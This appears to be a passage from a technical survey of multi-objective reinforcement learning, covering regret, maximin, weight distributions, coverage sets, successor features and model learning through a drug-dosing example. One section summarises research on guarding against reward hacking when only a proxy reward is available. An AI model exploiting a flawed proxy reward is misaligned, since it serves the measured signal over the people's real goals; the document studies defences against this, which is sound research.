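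The worst-case return does not reveal the fault either, since a flawless policy also scores 6.375. It would fall only if the regret at w = 1 exceeded 3.625. An average over evenly spread weights would also miss an error at a single point, but it would detect one over an interval. For example, prescribing B everywhere above 3/8 lowers the average from 7.56 to 7.06 but leaves the lowest return unchanged.

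This affects how to read the results from MAESTRO, a method by Lee and colleagues. It trains a language model against an adversary that moves the training weights towards those with low returns. They report much higher returns at the two extreme weights than near the centre, and conclude that the adversary concentrates on trade-offs where the rewards conflict. But a flawless model would often show the same pattern, because V\* is convex. In the dosing example, V\* is 9 and 10 at the ends and 6.5 in the middle. A low return in the middle is evidence that the rewards conflict, but does not by itself mean that the model could do better there. In practice, the adversary receives each reward ranked against others in the same batch, which removes the reward's overall level but still does not compare the model with V\*.

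The argument for using return is that estimating V\* takes a lot of compute. In Lee and colleagues' tests, training a separate model for each of eleven weight settings took about 102 GPU hours, compared with 9 for the single conditioned model.

Maximin also depends on where each reward's zero is set. Suppose the clinic records side effects as a penalty from −10 to 0 instead of recording freedom from them on a scale from 0 to 10. The return vectors of A, B and C become (10, −10), (7, −4) and (2, −1). Their lowest returns are now −10, −4 and −1, so maximin selects C instead of B, although no treatment has changed. Every regret stays the same, because the new zero shifts V\*(w) and the policy's return equally. Regret still depends on each reward's units.

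### Minimax regret for uncertain rewards

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies the regret criterion to cases where users cannot state a reward function precisely. The rewards for individual states and actions may be unknown, and the designer knows only a set of feasible reward functions. The adversary picks a reward function from this set, together with the policy that is best for it. The regret is that policy's return minus the return of the policy under test. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative because it optimizes for rewards under which every policy does badly.

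They aim to ask users for no more precision than a near-optimal policy requires. The dosing example shows how little precision that can be. If w could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best choice is B, with a worst-case regret of 3. The clinic can ask whether the patient would give up one point of efficacy for one point of freedom from side effects. If so, w is below 0.5, and always using C has a worst-case regret of 1. If not, w is above 0.5, and always using A has a worst-case regret of 1.5. A second question, about the one breakpoint left in the range, brings the regret to zero.

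Minimax regret gets harder to compute as the number of unknowns grows. The regret of a fixed policy is V\* minus a linear function, so it is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible set. With three preference weights that are nonnegative and sum to one but are otherwise unrestricted, the set has three corners. A planner can solve the ordinary problem at each corner and then look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. But if 20 rewards are known only to lie between individual upper and lower bounds, the set has more than a million corners.

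One way to avoid checking them all is to consider only the policies that are optimal for at least one feasible reward, as Regan and Boutilier do in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*. In the dosing example these are A, B and C. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) finds such policies faster by using the conditions under which each one is optimal, instead of solving a series of linear programs. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, and it is orders of magnitude faster than the earlier algorithm. However, Regan and Boutilier concede in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that this number is generally large enough to undermine the approach. They instead keep an approximate set, adding and removing policies as the user's answers narrow the range.

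### Worst-case return with a correlated proxy

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses maximin to guard against a faulty reward. The designer has only a proxy for the true reward. Liu and colleagues assume that the two have a correlation of r over the situations that an existing reference policy visits. Their general method, Max-Min, trains a policy for the least favourable reward that fits this assumption.

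In the linear version, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights. This is much like a change of preference weights, except that the correlation with the proxy sets the range of weights, whereas in the clinic an expert would set it. Liu and colleagues also shift and scale every candidate reward so that it has mean zero and variance one under the reference policy. This gives maximin a meaningful zero point, because a worst-case return above zero means that the policy beats the reference policy under every reward in the set. It does not show how close the policy is to the best possible one.

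They compared both versions with ORPO, which maximizes the proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, the proxy scored speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles, while the true reward counted commuting time instead of speed. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out political cost. The table gives the lowest return over all feature weights that fit the correlation, first for the features in the proxy and then for those in the true reward.

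| Task and method | Worst case, proxy's features | Worst case, true features | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, ORPO | −0.69 | −0.83 | 16.91 |
| Traffic, Max-Min | −0.06 | −0.06 | 12.70 |
| Traffic, linear Max-Min | 0.20 | −0.12 | 16.46 |
| Pandemic, ORPO | −2.41 | −2.65 | −1.04 |
| Pandemic, Max-Min | −1.11 | −1.11 | 1.25 |
| Pandemic, linear Max-Min | 0.65 | −0.17 | 3.65 |

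When only the weights were uncertain, the linear version was the only method that beat the reference policy in the worst case. It lost this guarantee when the true reward included a feature missing from training, and on the traffic task it then did slightly worse than the general version.

The traffic results also show that preparing for too many possible rewards can lower the return under the true one. The general version, which allows almost any reward that fits the correlation, scored about four points below ORPO on the true reward, while the linear version scored less than half a point below. Liu and colleagues introduced the linear form partly because a very broad set of rewards can make a policy overly cautious.

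They do not report regret, so it is unclear whether a worst-case return of −0.06 is close to the best any policy could achieve under those weights or far below it, and the two cases would call for different responses.

### Dirichlet distributions and the case for a uniform one

An average over test weights needs a distribution, and a common choice is the Dirichlet. With M rewards it has M positive concentration parameters α₁, …, α_M, and its density is proportional to

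w₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × w_M^(α_M − 1)

If S is the sum of the concentrations, the mean of weight i is μᵢ = αᵢ/S and its variance is μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)/(S + 1). Equal concentrations below 1 put most of the probability near the corners, where one reward has nearly all the weight. Equal concentrations above 1 put more of it near the centre, and concentrations of exactly 1 spread it evenly.

The table shows three symmetric distributions for the dosing example.

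| Both concentrations | Share of weights below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Share where C, B and A are best | Average of always B | Average of perfect switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 42%, 19%, 39% | 6.5 | 8.08 |
| 1 | 20% | 38%, 29%, 33% | 6.5 | 7.56 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 22%, 64%, 14% | 6.5 | 6.73 |

All three distributions have a mean of 0.5, so B's average is the same under each. The benefit of adapting to w falls from 1.58 to 0.23 as the weights gather in the centre. If these distributions are used for training, a conditioned policy trains far less on weights near the ends of the range with a concentration of 5 than with 0.5. The best concentration depends on the rewards. Lee and colleagues found that 5 was the best of these three for one pair of language-model rewards and the worst for another.

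Multiplying all the concentration parameters of a Dirichlet distribution by the same factor greater than one keeps its mean and narrows its spread, so the distribution can be concentrated around any single choice of weights w. Lee and colleagues use this to connect the average with the worst case. If the return varies continuously with w, the lowest average return under any Dirichlet distribution equals the lowest return at any single choice of weights.

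A uniform distribution over an expert's stated range is easiest to defend for a fixed policy, because only the mean matters. The clinic needs to believe only that the mean is close enough to the middle of the range that the same policy has the best average, even if some weights are more likely than others. B has the best average for any mean between 3/8 and 2/3, so a range from 0 to 1 leaves plenty of room for error. A mean close to a breakpoint would leave very little. *Methodological comparisons for benefit-risk assessment in complex decision-making* describes such a case in a comparison of the drug rimonabant with a placebo. The weights came from a basic survey of team members, and small adjustments to them changed the preferred treatment.

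The uniform distribution also has to be on a sensible scale, because changing a reward's units moves the breakpoints. If the clinic recorded freedom from side effects in units one-tenth the size, a uniform distribution would select C instead of B. Experts therefore need to state their range of weights in units whose trade-offs they understand.

When weights are sampled uniformly, a single reward also dominates less often as the number of rewards grows. One reward has more than half the total weight in 75% of samples with three rewards, but in only 2% with ten. A developer who samples weights uniformly for ten rewards will therefore rarely train for a user who cares mainly about one.

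Sharma and colleagues rescale the simulated returns at each w so that the lowest observed return becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then average over their evenly spread weights. This prevents weights with a wide spread of returns from dominating the average, but it also makes a loss of a given size count more at weights where the spread is narrow. In the dosing example, returns span 9 points at w = 0 but only 1.5 at w = 0.5, so a one-point loss at w = 0.5 would count six times as much as one at w = 0.

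When the probabilities are uncertain, looking at more than the average can help. *Using social choice theory and acceptability analysis* describes a method that puts a distribution on the weights and finds the weights for which each option ranks first. Under a uniform distribution, B comes last by this measure because it ranks first for only 29% of weights. An extended version also counts lower rankings to find good compromises, and B never ranks below second.

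A distribution estimated from patients' answers can replace the uniform assumption. *A simulated maximum likelihood procedure for analyzing imprecise trade‐off thresholds* fits a Dirichlet distribution to the limits that patients' choices place on their weights. Patients first rank the benefits and harms, then compare pairs of outcomes to narrow the limits on each trade-off. In computational experiments, one round of narrowing per trade-off was enough for reasonable estimates. The distribution's concentrations can also depend on patients' characteristics, so a clinic could use one distribution for palliative patients and another for the rest.

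## Choosing a finite set of training weights that covers the range

In the dosing example, every fixed policy has a regret of at least 3 somewhere between w = 0 and w = 1. A clinic that stores several policies and switches among them can do better, but each policy requires its own training run. The clinic therefore needs a small set of training weights that produces at least one good policy for every w in the range.

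A set of policies covers a test range to within ε if, for every weight in the range, at least one policy in the set has regret of at most ε. When ε is zero and the range includes all preference weights, the set is a convex coverage set. A, B and C together cover the range from 0 to 1 exactly. A and C alone cover it to within 1.24. Their regret is highest at w = 9/17, where each returns 5.29 and B returns 6.53.

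### Evenly spaced training weights

The loss bound for a fixed policy gives a sufficient number of evenly spaced training weights. Let D be the largest difference in any one return between two policies that are optimal somewhere in the range. With two rewards, raising one weight by h lowers the other by h, so the weights change by 2h in total and the regret is at most 2hD. The regret stays within ε if h is at most ε/(2D). Each training weight therefore covers ε/(2D) on either side, an interval of width ε/D, so D/ε training weights (rounded up) cover the range from 0 to 1.

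Efficacy returns in the example range from 2 to 10, and returns for freedom from side effects range from 0 to 9, so D is 9. For ε = 1, the clinic needs nine training weights: 1/18, 3/18, 5/18 and so on up to 17/18. The first three runs produce C, the next three B and the last three A. Six of the nine runs are redundant because the bound allows for a new policy at every step, while the example has only three policies.

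The number of training weights needed rises steeply with the number of rewards. With M rewards, only M − 1 of the weights can vary freely because their sum is fixed, so the number of evenly spaced training weights grows roughly as (D/ε)^(M − 1). Halving ε doubles the number with two rewards and multiplies it by about eight with four. If D is 9 and ε is 1, an even grid that includes the extreme weights needs 10 points with two rewards, 91 with three and 1,330 with four.

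### Optimistic linear support

The clinic can avoid most of the wasted runs by using each result to choose the next training weight. Optimistic linear support does this with any algorithm that solves the ordinary single-reward problem. *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) applied convex coverage sets to problems where several agents must coordinate.

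The method trains only at corner weights, which are the ends of the range and the weights where the best stored policy changes. Between two neighbouring corners, the return of the best stored policy is a straight line. V\* is convex, so the gap between V\* and that line is also convex, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. The largest regret over the range is therefore at a corner.

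In the dosing example the method works as follows:

1. It trains at w = 0 and w = 1, and finds C with a return of 9 and A with a return of 10.
2. The lines of C and A, 9 − 7w and 10w, cross at w = 9/17, or about 0.529. Both policies return 5.29 there.
3. Since V\* is convex, it cannot rise above the straight line from 9 at w = 0 to 10 at w = 1, which has a height of 9.53 at the new corner. A new policy could therefore improve the return there by at most 9.53 − 5.29 = 4.24.
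4. It trains at 9/17 and finds B, which returns 6.53. The actual improvement is 1.24.
5. B's line crosses C's at 0.375 and A's at 0.667. By the same reasoning as in step 3, the largest possible improvement is now 0.875 at each of these corners.
6. It trains at both and finds nothing better than the policies it already has. No unchecked corners remain, so A, B and C cover the range exactly.

The name comes from step 3, where the method assumes the best return that the earlier results allow. When several corners are unchecked, it trains first at the one with the largest possible improvement.

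Exact coverage takes five runs here. A clinic that accepts ε = 1 can stop after three, because the bound of 0.875 is already below 1, whereas the even grid needed nine. A narrower range reduces the number of runs further. If all patients have weights between 0.6 and 1, the method trains at those two weights and finds B and A. Their lines cross at 0.667, where no policy could do more than 0.5 better, so two runs are enough.

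With three or more rewards, the lines become planes, and the corners are points where several planes meet. A small linear program calculates the largest possible improvement at each corner.

### Small sets of language models

In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) use the convexity of V\* to decide which language models to produce. Their method, PALM, starts with a grid of weights. It produces a model for a grid point only if it cannot show that an existing model is good enough there, and at the end it discards redundant models. V\* stays convex under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the penalty does not depend on w and so lowers each model's line by a constant.

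Kim and colleagues make the grid's steps finer for small weights, down to a minimum size, because they want the loss to be small as a percentage of V\* as well as in absolute terms. Rounding a weight of 0.05 to 0.1 doubles the importance of that reward, while rounding 0.5 to 0.55 increases it by only 10%.

PALM was tested on four tasks. For two of them, a model was fine-tuned for each choice of weights. For the other two, existing models were combined while generating text. The table shows the largest set reported for each task.

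| Task | Rewards | Grid points | Models produced | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

Kim and colleagues compared these sets with sets of the same size at evenly spaced or random weights, using the largest loss over held-out test weights. Measured as a percentage, PALM's loss was the lowest or close to it at every size. In absolute terms, it did worse in a few cases with small sets. The comparison favours PALM somewhat because, unlike the other methods, it produced more models than it kept and could choose among them. However, PALM also usually did better than a version that started from an even grid and produced a similar number of models.

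An example from the safety task shows how even spacing wastes a model, as the nine-point grid does. The evenly spaced set had three models, one at each extreme and one at (0.5, 0.5). When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the middle model gave almost the same answer as the model at (0, 1). PALM placed its third model at about (0.70, 0.30), and that model's answer differed from those at both extremes.

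HelpSteer has 19 rewards, but many are correlated. Kim and colleagues built their sets of training weights from four rewards that overlapped little, then tested them on weights spread over all 19, and the losses rose only moderately. When rewards tend to rise and fall together, the grid may need to cover far fewer rewards than the full list.

### Successor features and generalized policy improvement

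So far the clinic has chosen one stored policy for the whole treatment, but it can often do better by combining several. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) showed how to do this without further training.

For each stored policy πⱼ, the method also stores its successor features ψⱼ(s, a), the vector of expected discounted totals of each reward if the decision-maker takes action a in state s and then follows πⱼ. A return vector gives these totals only from the start of treatment, whereas successor features give them for every state and action. Successor features do not depend on the preference weights, so for any new weights w, the expected weighted return of each action under each policy is w·ψⱼ(s, a).

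Generalized policy improvement (GPI) then takes the action with the highest score under any stored policy:

π(s) = the action a that maximizes maxⱼ w·ψⱼ(s, a)

For example, suppose half of the clinic's patients are fit and half are frail, and treatment takes two visits. A patient who gets different doses at the two visits gains nothing on either reward. Policy A gives everyone the strong dose twice and policy C gives everyone the gentle dose twice, with these returns for efficacy and freedom from side effects:

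| Patient | Strong dose twice | Gentle dose twice |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | (12, 0) | (2, 6) |
| Frail | (8, 0) | (2, 12) |
| Average | (10, 0) | (2, 9) |

At w = 0.5, the strong course scores 6 for a fit patient and the gentle course scores 4. For a frail patient, the strong course scores 4 and the gentle course scores 7. GPI therefore gives fit patients the strong course and frail patients the gentle one. Its average return vector is (7, 6), the same as that of policy B, which the clinic never trained. The weighted return is 6.5, compared with 5.5 for the better of the two stored policies. A and C are enough for GPI to be optimal at every weight, because fit patients should switch to the strong course at w = 3/8 and frail patients at w = 2/3.

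If the successor features are exact, GPI never does worse than the best stored policy. Suppose πⱼ gives the highest score in the current state. That score is the expected return if the agent follows πⱼ after the current action. In the next state, GPI compares all the policies again and takes an action that scores at least as high as the one πⱼ would have taken. Each new comparison can therefore raise the expected return but cannot lower it.

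Barreto and colleagues also bound how far GPI can fall short of the optimum. In any state and after any first action, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + η)

- minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance from the new weights to the nearest training weights.
- φ_max is the length of the largest reward vector that a single step can give, so multiplying it by the distance limits how much a step's weighted reward can change.
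- η is the largest error in the estimated scores. It is zero if the successor features and the new weights are exact.
- 1/(1 − γ) adds up these amounts over all future steps, with later steps discounted.
- The factor 2 allows for a difference in both directions: the best policy may gain from the change of weights while the stored policy loses.

According to this bound, a developer can guarantee good performance across the whole range by choosing training weights so that every possible w is close to one of them. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only when the current weights are further than some threshold from all earlier weights.

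This guarantee requires more training weights than the earlier bound, though. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the original policy A earns (1, 0) at each step, which adds up to its return of (10, 0). If no reward vector is longer than 1 and the estimates are exact, the bound is 20 times the distance to the nearest training weight. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 then takes 15 evenly spaced training weights. The earlier bound needed only nine, and it also applies to GPI, since GPI does at least as well as the nearest stored policy. If the clinic trained only at w = 0 and w = 1, the newer bound would allow a loss of 14.1 at w = 0.5, although no policy can earn more than 6.5 there.

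Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated four-room building, where an agent collected some kinds of object and avoided others. The weights on the objects changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. The method's average return was more than double that of an algorithm that reuses old policies at random intervals, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. But all the agents kept learning during each task, so these figures do not measure how well the stored policies alone could perform immediately after a change.

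### Choosing which policies to combine

GPI does not specify which policies to store. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) uses optimistic linear support to choose the training weights and GPI to combine the resulting policies. GPI is provably optimal at every weight once the stored policies form a convex coverage set. Before then, if at every weight some stored policy is within ε of optimal, the GPI policy is too, and it may be closer.

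The clearest result comes from Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step. More valuable treasures are further away, and ten policies are each optimal for some weights. GPI was optimal at every weight after three training runs, while choosing one stored policy at a time took 13 runs to get there.

However, a developer would not have known to stop after three. The method calculates the possible improvement over the best single stored policy, not over GPI, so it would have kept training at the remaining corners.

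Alegre and colleagues also compared two other ways to choose training weights. One picks them at random. The other, worst-case policy iteration, trains next on the weights where the best stored policy has the lowest return, and stops when that return no longer improves. In Deep Sea Treasure, worst-case policy iteration stopped too early and missed useful policies.

The same can happen in the dosing example. If worst-case policy iteration starts at w = 0.5, it finds B and then finds C at w = 0. No further policy can raise the lowest return, so the method stops without finding A. Optimistic linear support always trains at both ends of the range, so it would have found A.

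The results were similar in larger tasks. In the four-room task with three kinds of object, worst-case policy iteration did better for the first five runs and then stopped improving, while optimistic linear support kept improving. With a simulated robot arm, four targets and neural networks as function approximators, optimistic linear support with GPI solved the task after five runs, and the other methods had not matched it after 15.

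In a final test on the robot arm, Alegre and colleagues measured transfer without further training. They changed the weights at random every 10,000 steps and used GPI with the policies from each method. The policies from optimistic linear support always earned at least as much reward as those from the other methods. They also earned at least as much as a standard deep Q-learning agent that had to relearn after every change.

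Ranking corners by their possible improvement can also waste runs. In the dosing example, the corners at 0.375 and 0.667 each had a possible improvement of 0.875 and an actual improvement of zero. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) therefore ranks corners by the improvement that GPI is guaranteed to achieve there. Similar rules can also be used to choose weights for training a conditioned policy.

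### A smaller set of base policies

GPI uses the same weights w in every state. The option keyboard, an extension of GPI, adds a second policy that chooses a weight vector for each state and passes it to GPI in place of w. These weights can be negative. Varying the weights this way lets the same stored policies produce many more behaviours.

In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) developed a method for choosing the stored policies, which they call base policies. The method starts with one base policy, for instance one for equal weights, and trains the second policy to get the highest return it can at the corner weights using that base policy. It then looks for a corner where some action would increase the return but no choice of internal weights would select it. If it finds one, it trains a new base policy for that corner's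 weights and repeats the process. Alegre and colleagues prove that the final set is never larger than the smallest convex coverage set and that the combined policy is optimal for every w.

In a highway simulation, for example, the agent had to drive fast and keep to the right-hand lane. It used one base policy to accelerate while that lane was occupied, switched to a second to move over, and then returned to the first. The second policy's internal weights stayed nearly constant for the first ten steps, while the car's controls changed repeatedly. This suggests why choosing internal weights can be easier to learn than choosing actions directly.

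In Minecart, a mining task with three rewards, the method came close to the best possible return with two or three base policies. In a task where a robot arm moves a block towards several targets, its lead over the 2022 method widened as the number of rewards rose from two to eight. Both methods had the same number of environment interactions per base policy, and the newer one used half of its interactions on the second policy.

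Choosing training weights carefully mattered less as the number of rewards grew. A version that picked base policies at random did worse than the full method on the highway task, but gradually caught up with it on the block-moving task. More rewards gave the second policy more ways to combine whatever base policies it had.

Using fewer base policies moves part of the work to training the second policy, which receives w as an input and has to respond well to every value. The whole problem therefore shrinks less than the number of base policies does. The proof of optimality also assumes that the second policy's training succeeds completely.

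### How many policies exact coverage can require

The dosing example needs only three policies, but other problems need far more. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) shows that the number can double with every additional decision. Suppose a planner makes ten decisions, each with its own pair of rewards, and each decision gives a point to one reward in its pair. A user might care more about either reward in each pair, so each of the 1,024 combinations of choices is best for someone. An exact set of complete policies has to include them all.

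GPI needs only one stored policy in this example. Each decision leaves the later ones unchanged, so the successor features of its two options differ only in which reward receives the point, and GPI chooses the option that gives it to the reward with the larger weight. The number of complete policies can therefore be much larger than the number a developer must store.

Even with only two rewards, the best achievable value can have many linear pieces as w changes. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, 2018) studies routes through a network in which the cost of each link changes linearly with a single number, much as a weighted reward changes with w. It constructs networks of n points where the best route's cost has n^Ω(log n) linear pieces, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. This holds even for planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing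 links. Yang notes that such networks can be turned into planning problems with two rewards.

Allowing a small regret avoids this explosion when there are two rewards. The number of evenly spaced training weights needed, D/ε, depends on the size of the problem only through D. If the returns stay within a range that keeps D at 9, nine training weights guarantee a regret of at most 1, however many policies are optimal at some weight. When there are many such policies, most of them must be nearly interchangeable with a neighbour.

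With many rewards, even approximate coverage can take a lot of computation in the worst case. For M rewards, Kim and colleagues prove that PALM keeps at most M × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(M − 1) models, where μ and α set the relative and absolute tolerances. With four rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this comes to about 86 million models. Their four-reward experiment kept five, so this bound is a poor guide to how many models a particular task needs. In optimistic linear support, the number of corner weights generally grows exponentially with the number of rewards, so listing them may be impractical even if few need a training run.

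### Imperfect training runs

Both optimistic linear support and PALM rely on each training run finding the best or nearly the best policy for its weights. If every run comes within some margin of the optimum, optimistic linear support still covers the range to within that margin. In PALM, the training error adds to the tolerance the developer chose.

A developer rarely knows the margin, and one poor run can make the method miss a policy. Suppose the run at w = 9/17 gets stuck and returns A again. The method has then checked every corner it has found, so it stops with only A and C. It reports exact coverage, but the true regret at that weight is 1.24. A second run from a different starting point might find B, but another failure would not prove that B does not exist.

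Errors also affect the calculation of possible improvements, because the upper limit on V\* is valid only if the returns at the training weights are optimal. If a run returns 8 at w = 0 when 9 is possible, the limit at 9/17 is too low by 0.47. The developer can correct for this by adding a known margin to every return, but a larger margin means that more corners need checking.

Kim and colleagues measure regret against the best performance their training procedure achieves in practice. This makes the comparison possible, but a set of training weights can then have low regret only because the procedure does badly at every weight.

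Storing only part of each policy can reduce the number of training runs. In Yang's method, the planner chooses only a small set of first actions in advance and works out the rest once the weights are known. For a problem with d decisions, one first action can be enough where a set of complete policies would need 2^d of them. The method requires knowing how the environment responds to each action.

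## Learning a model of the environment that can be replanned for new weights

A clinic with a model of the dynamics can plan a policy once it knows a patient's weights w, whereas stored policies have to be trained beforehand. The clinic can use the same model for every patient because the dynamics P(s′ | s, a) do not depend on w.

A standard planning method is value iteration. For given weights w, it estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the update

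Q(s, a) ← w·r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge, and the best action in each state is the one with the highest value. If the model is exact, the resulting policy has zero regret at every w. In the dosing example, the clinic would get A at w = 0.9 and C at w = 0.2 without having trained either.

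A slightly wrong model leads to only a small loss in return. If its estimate of every policy's weighted return is off by at most d, the planner can overestimate the policy it picks by d and underestimate the best one by d, so the regret is at most 2d. Suppose the model estimates 5.9 for B and 6.0 for C at w = 0.5, where the true returns are 6.5 and 5.5. The clinic picks C and loses 1.0. The larger of the two errors is 0.6, so the bound is 1.2.

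### How many samples all weights require

A developer who has no model may still have a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, worked out how many such queries are enough to plan well for every w. The problem has S states, A actions and m known rewards between 0 and 1, and H stands for 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. With a probability of at least 3/4, the regret must be at most ε for all weights at once and from every starting state. In the worst case this takes about

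(S × A × H³ / ε²) × min{S, 1 + ln m}

queries, apart from factors that are logarithmic in S, A, H and 1/ε.

Handling a single known reward takes about S × A × H³ / ε² queries, so handling all weights multiplies that number by the last factor. This factor is 1.7 for two rewards, 3.3 for ten and 5.6 for a hundred. Earlier bounds for this kind of simulator grew in proportion to m.

Wang's method queries every state-action pair equally often and uses the observed frequencies as the model. When a user supplies weights, it rounds the weighted reward to a nearby one on a finite list and plans for that. The list contains the plain averages of k rewards drawn from the m available, with repeats allowed. Once k is about ln(4SA)/(2η²), at least one of these averages is within η of the weighted reward in every state and action, which can be shown by drawing the k rewards at random with the weights as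 probabilities. The list has at most m^k entries, and the number of samples needed to handle all of them grows with the logarithm of that count, k ln m, so it grows only logarithmically with m.

Using one very fine list would add a further factor of about H²/ε². Wang avoids this by approximating each reward in stages, from coarse to fine. The finer lists are longer, but the corrections between stages are smaller and vary less from sample to sample, which offsets the extra length.

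The factor never exceeds S because S times as many samples make the model good enough for any reward between 0 and 1, including rewards that nobody has specified yet. Wang also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. In the hard problems, actions lead to d possible outcomes with unknown probabilities, and each reward function rewards a different subset of the outcomes. To handle all 2^d subsets, the learner must estimate about d separate probabilities, and d is roughly the logarithm of the number of reward functions.

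Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar logarithmic increase in the data needed for a finite list of known rewards. Their learner has to play through whole episodes instead of querying any state directly, so the two counts are in different units. Their guarantee also covers only the listed rewards, while Wang's covers every mixture. If a clinic listed efficacy and freedom from side effects, Chen and Zhang's method would give it policies A and C but not B, which is the best policy at w = 0.5.

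Wang's assumptions don't fit a hospital, which cannot try every drug equally often in every kind of patient and has few records of unusual treatments. The result also counts only queries, not planning time. Its explicit constants are large. With 100 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated regret of 1 on a scale of 10, the smaller of Wang's two formulas gives about 19 billion queries per state and action. That many queries are enough but may not be necessary, and the result is more useful for predicting how the number of queries grows than for planning a study.

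### Models too simple to be exact

Wang's model is a table that can hold any transition probabilities, so more data always improves it. But if a tumour grows along a curve and the model can only represent a straight line, more data cannot correct the mismatch. Sharma and colleagues study models with this kind of limitation. They want simple models because clinicians can inspect them and because faithful simulators, such as a lung on a chip, are expensive to run. The developer can use the true simulator while learning the model but must later plan with the model alone.

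The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed transitions most probable. This weights transitions by how often they occur, so a simple model may use its limited capacity to predict the effects of a drug that no good policy would prescribe, and fail to capture the difference between two drugs that are both serious candidates.

Decision-focused learning instead selects a model by the plans it produces. The developer picks parameters θ, plans with the resulting model, runs the plan in the true environment and measures the return. The best θ is the one whose plan gets the highest return, even if the model's predictions are poor.

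Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with an artificial two-dimensional world. The agent starts at (0, 0), and each move changes either the first coordinate by 1.5 or the second by 5, but the model must use the same step length for both. One reward depends only on the first coordinate. The other grows with the second coordinate up to 13 and then drops to −201.

If the agent moves in both directions equally often, maximum likelihood gives a step length of 3.25, halfway between the true values. Decision-focused learning with all the weight on the first reward gives 1.5, the true value for the only coordinate that affects the weighted reward. This model causes a mistake when the other reward gets some weight. From 10 on the second coordinate, it predicts that another move leads to 11.5 and a higher reward, but the move actually leads to 15, past the drop. The maximum-likelihood model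 predicts 13.25, so an agent planning with it avoids the move, even though the model is wrong about both coordinates.

### Why models tie under one reward

Decision-focused learning often has no unique answer, because all models that lead to the same plan earn the same return. Models that tie at the training weight can perform very differently at other weights, as the dosing example shows. Suppose a clinic trains at w = 0.9, where A is best. One model predicts A and B correctly but puts C at (2, 4) instead of (2, 9). A second predicts A correctly but puts B at (7, 0) and C at (2, 1). Both recommend A at 0.9, so decision-focused learning scores them equally. At w = 0.2, the first model recommends B, with a regret of 1.4, while the second still recommends A, with a regret of 5.6.

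*Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the work, reports the same result. Two models of the two-dimensional world both earned 51 at the training weight, but at another weight one earned about 15 and the other about 40. In a later test with a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley, models that tied at a weight of 0.95 already earned different amounts at 0.94.

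Researchers had regarded these ties as helpful because a search succeeds if it finds any of the tied models. When weights can change, the ties also help because the developer can choose among those models with little or no loss of return at the training weight.

### The robust objective

Sharma and colleagues make that choice by testing each model over the whole range of weights that might occur after deployment. Let π(θ, w) be the policy that a planner finds with model θ at weights w, and let w₀ be the training weights. Their robust decision-focused objective, written with returns, is to

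maximize the average of w·J(π(θ, w)) over the deployment weights, subject to w₀·J(π(θ, w₀)) ≥ δ

The returns J are measured in the true environment. The floor δ protects the users whose weights the developer already knows. If δ equals the best return that any model of this form achieves at w₀, the objective only chooses among the models that achieve that return. A lower δ allows some loss at w₀ in exchange for a higher average.

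The planner makes a new policy for each w, so the spread of the weights matters here, not only their mean. The objective is an average over the weights, so optimizing it can still sacrifice performance on rare ones.

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the floor into part of the score:

average return over the range + λ × return at w₀

With λ = 0, the training weights get no special protection, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary decision-focused learning. Dividing the score by 1 + λ gives a weighted average in which the training weights have a share of λ/(1 + λ) and the range has the rest, so each has half at λ = 1. The algorithm adjusts λ during training according to whether the return at w₀ meets the floor. A developer can also try several values of λ and keep the smallest one that meets the floor.

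The learning procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of evenly spaced weights in the range, and add w₀.
2. Plan with the current model at each of these weights.
3. Measure how well each plan does under the true dynamics.
4. Calculate how a small change in θ would change the plans, and how the changed plans would affect the score.
5. Adjust θ accordingly and return to step 2 until the score stops improving.

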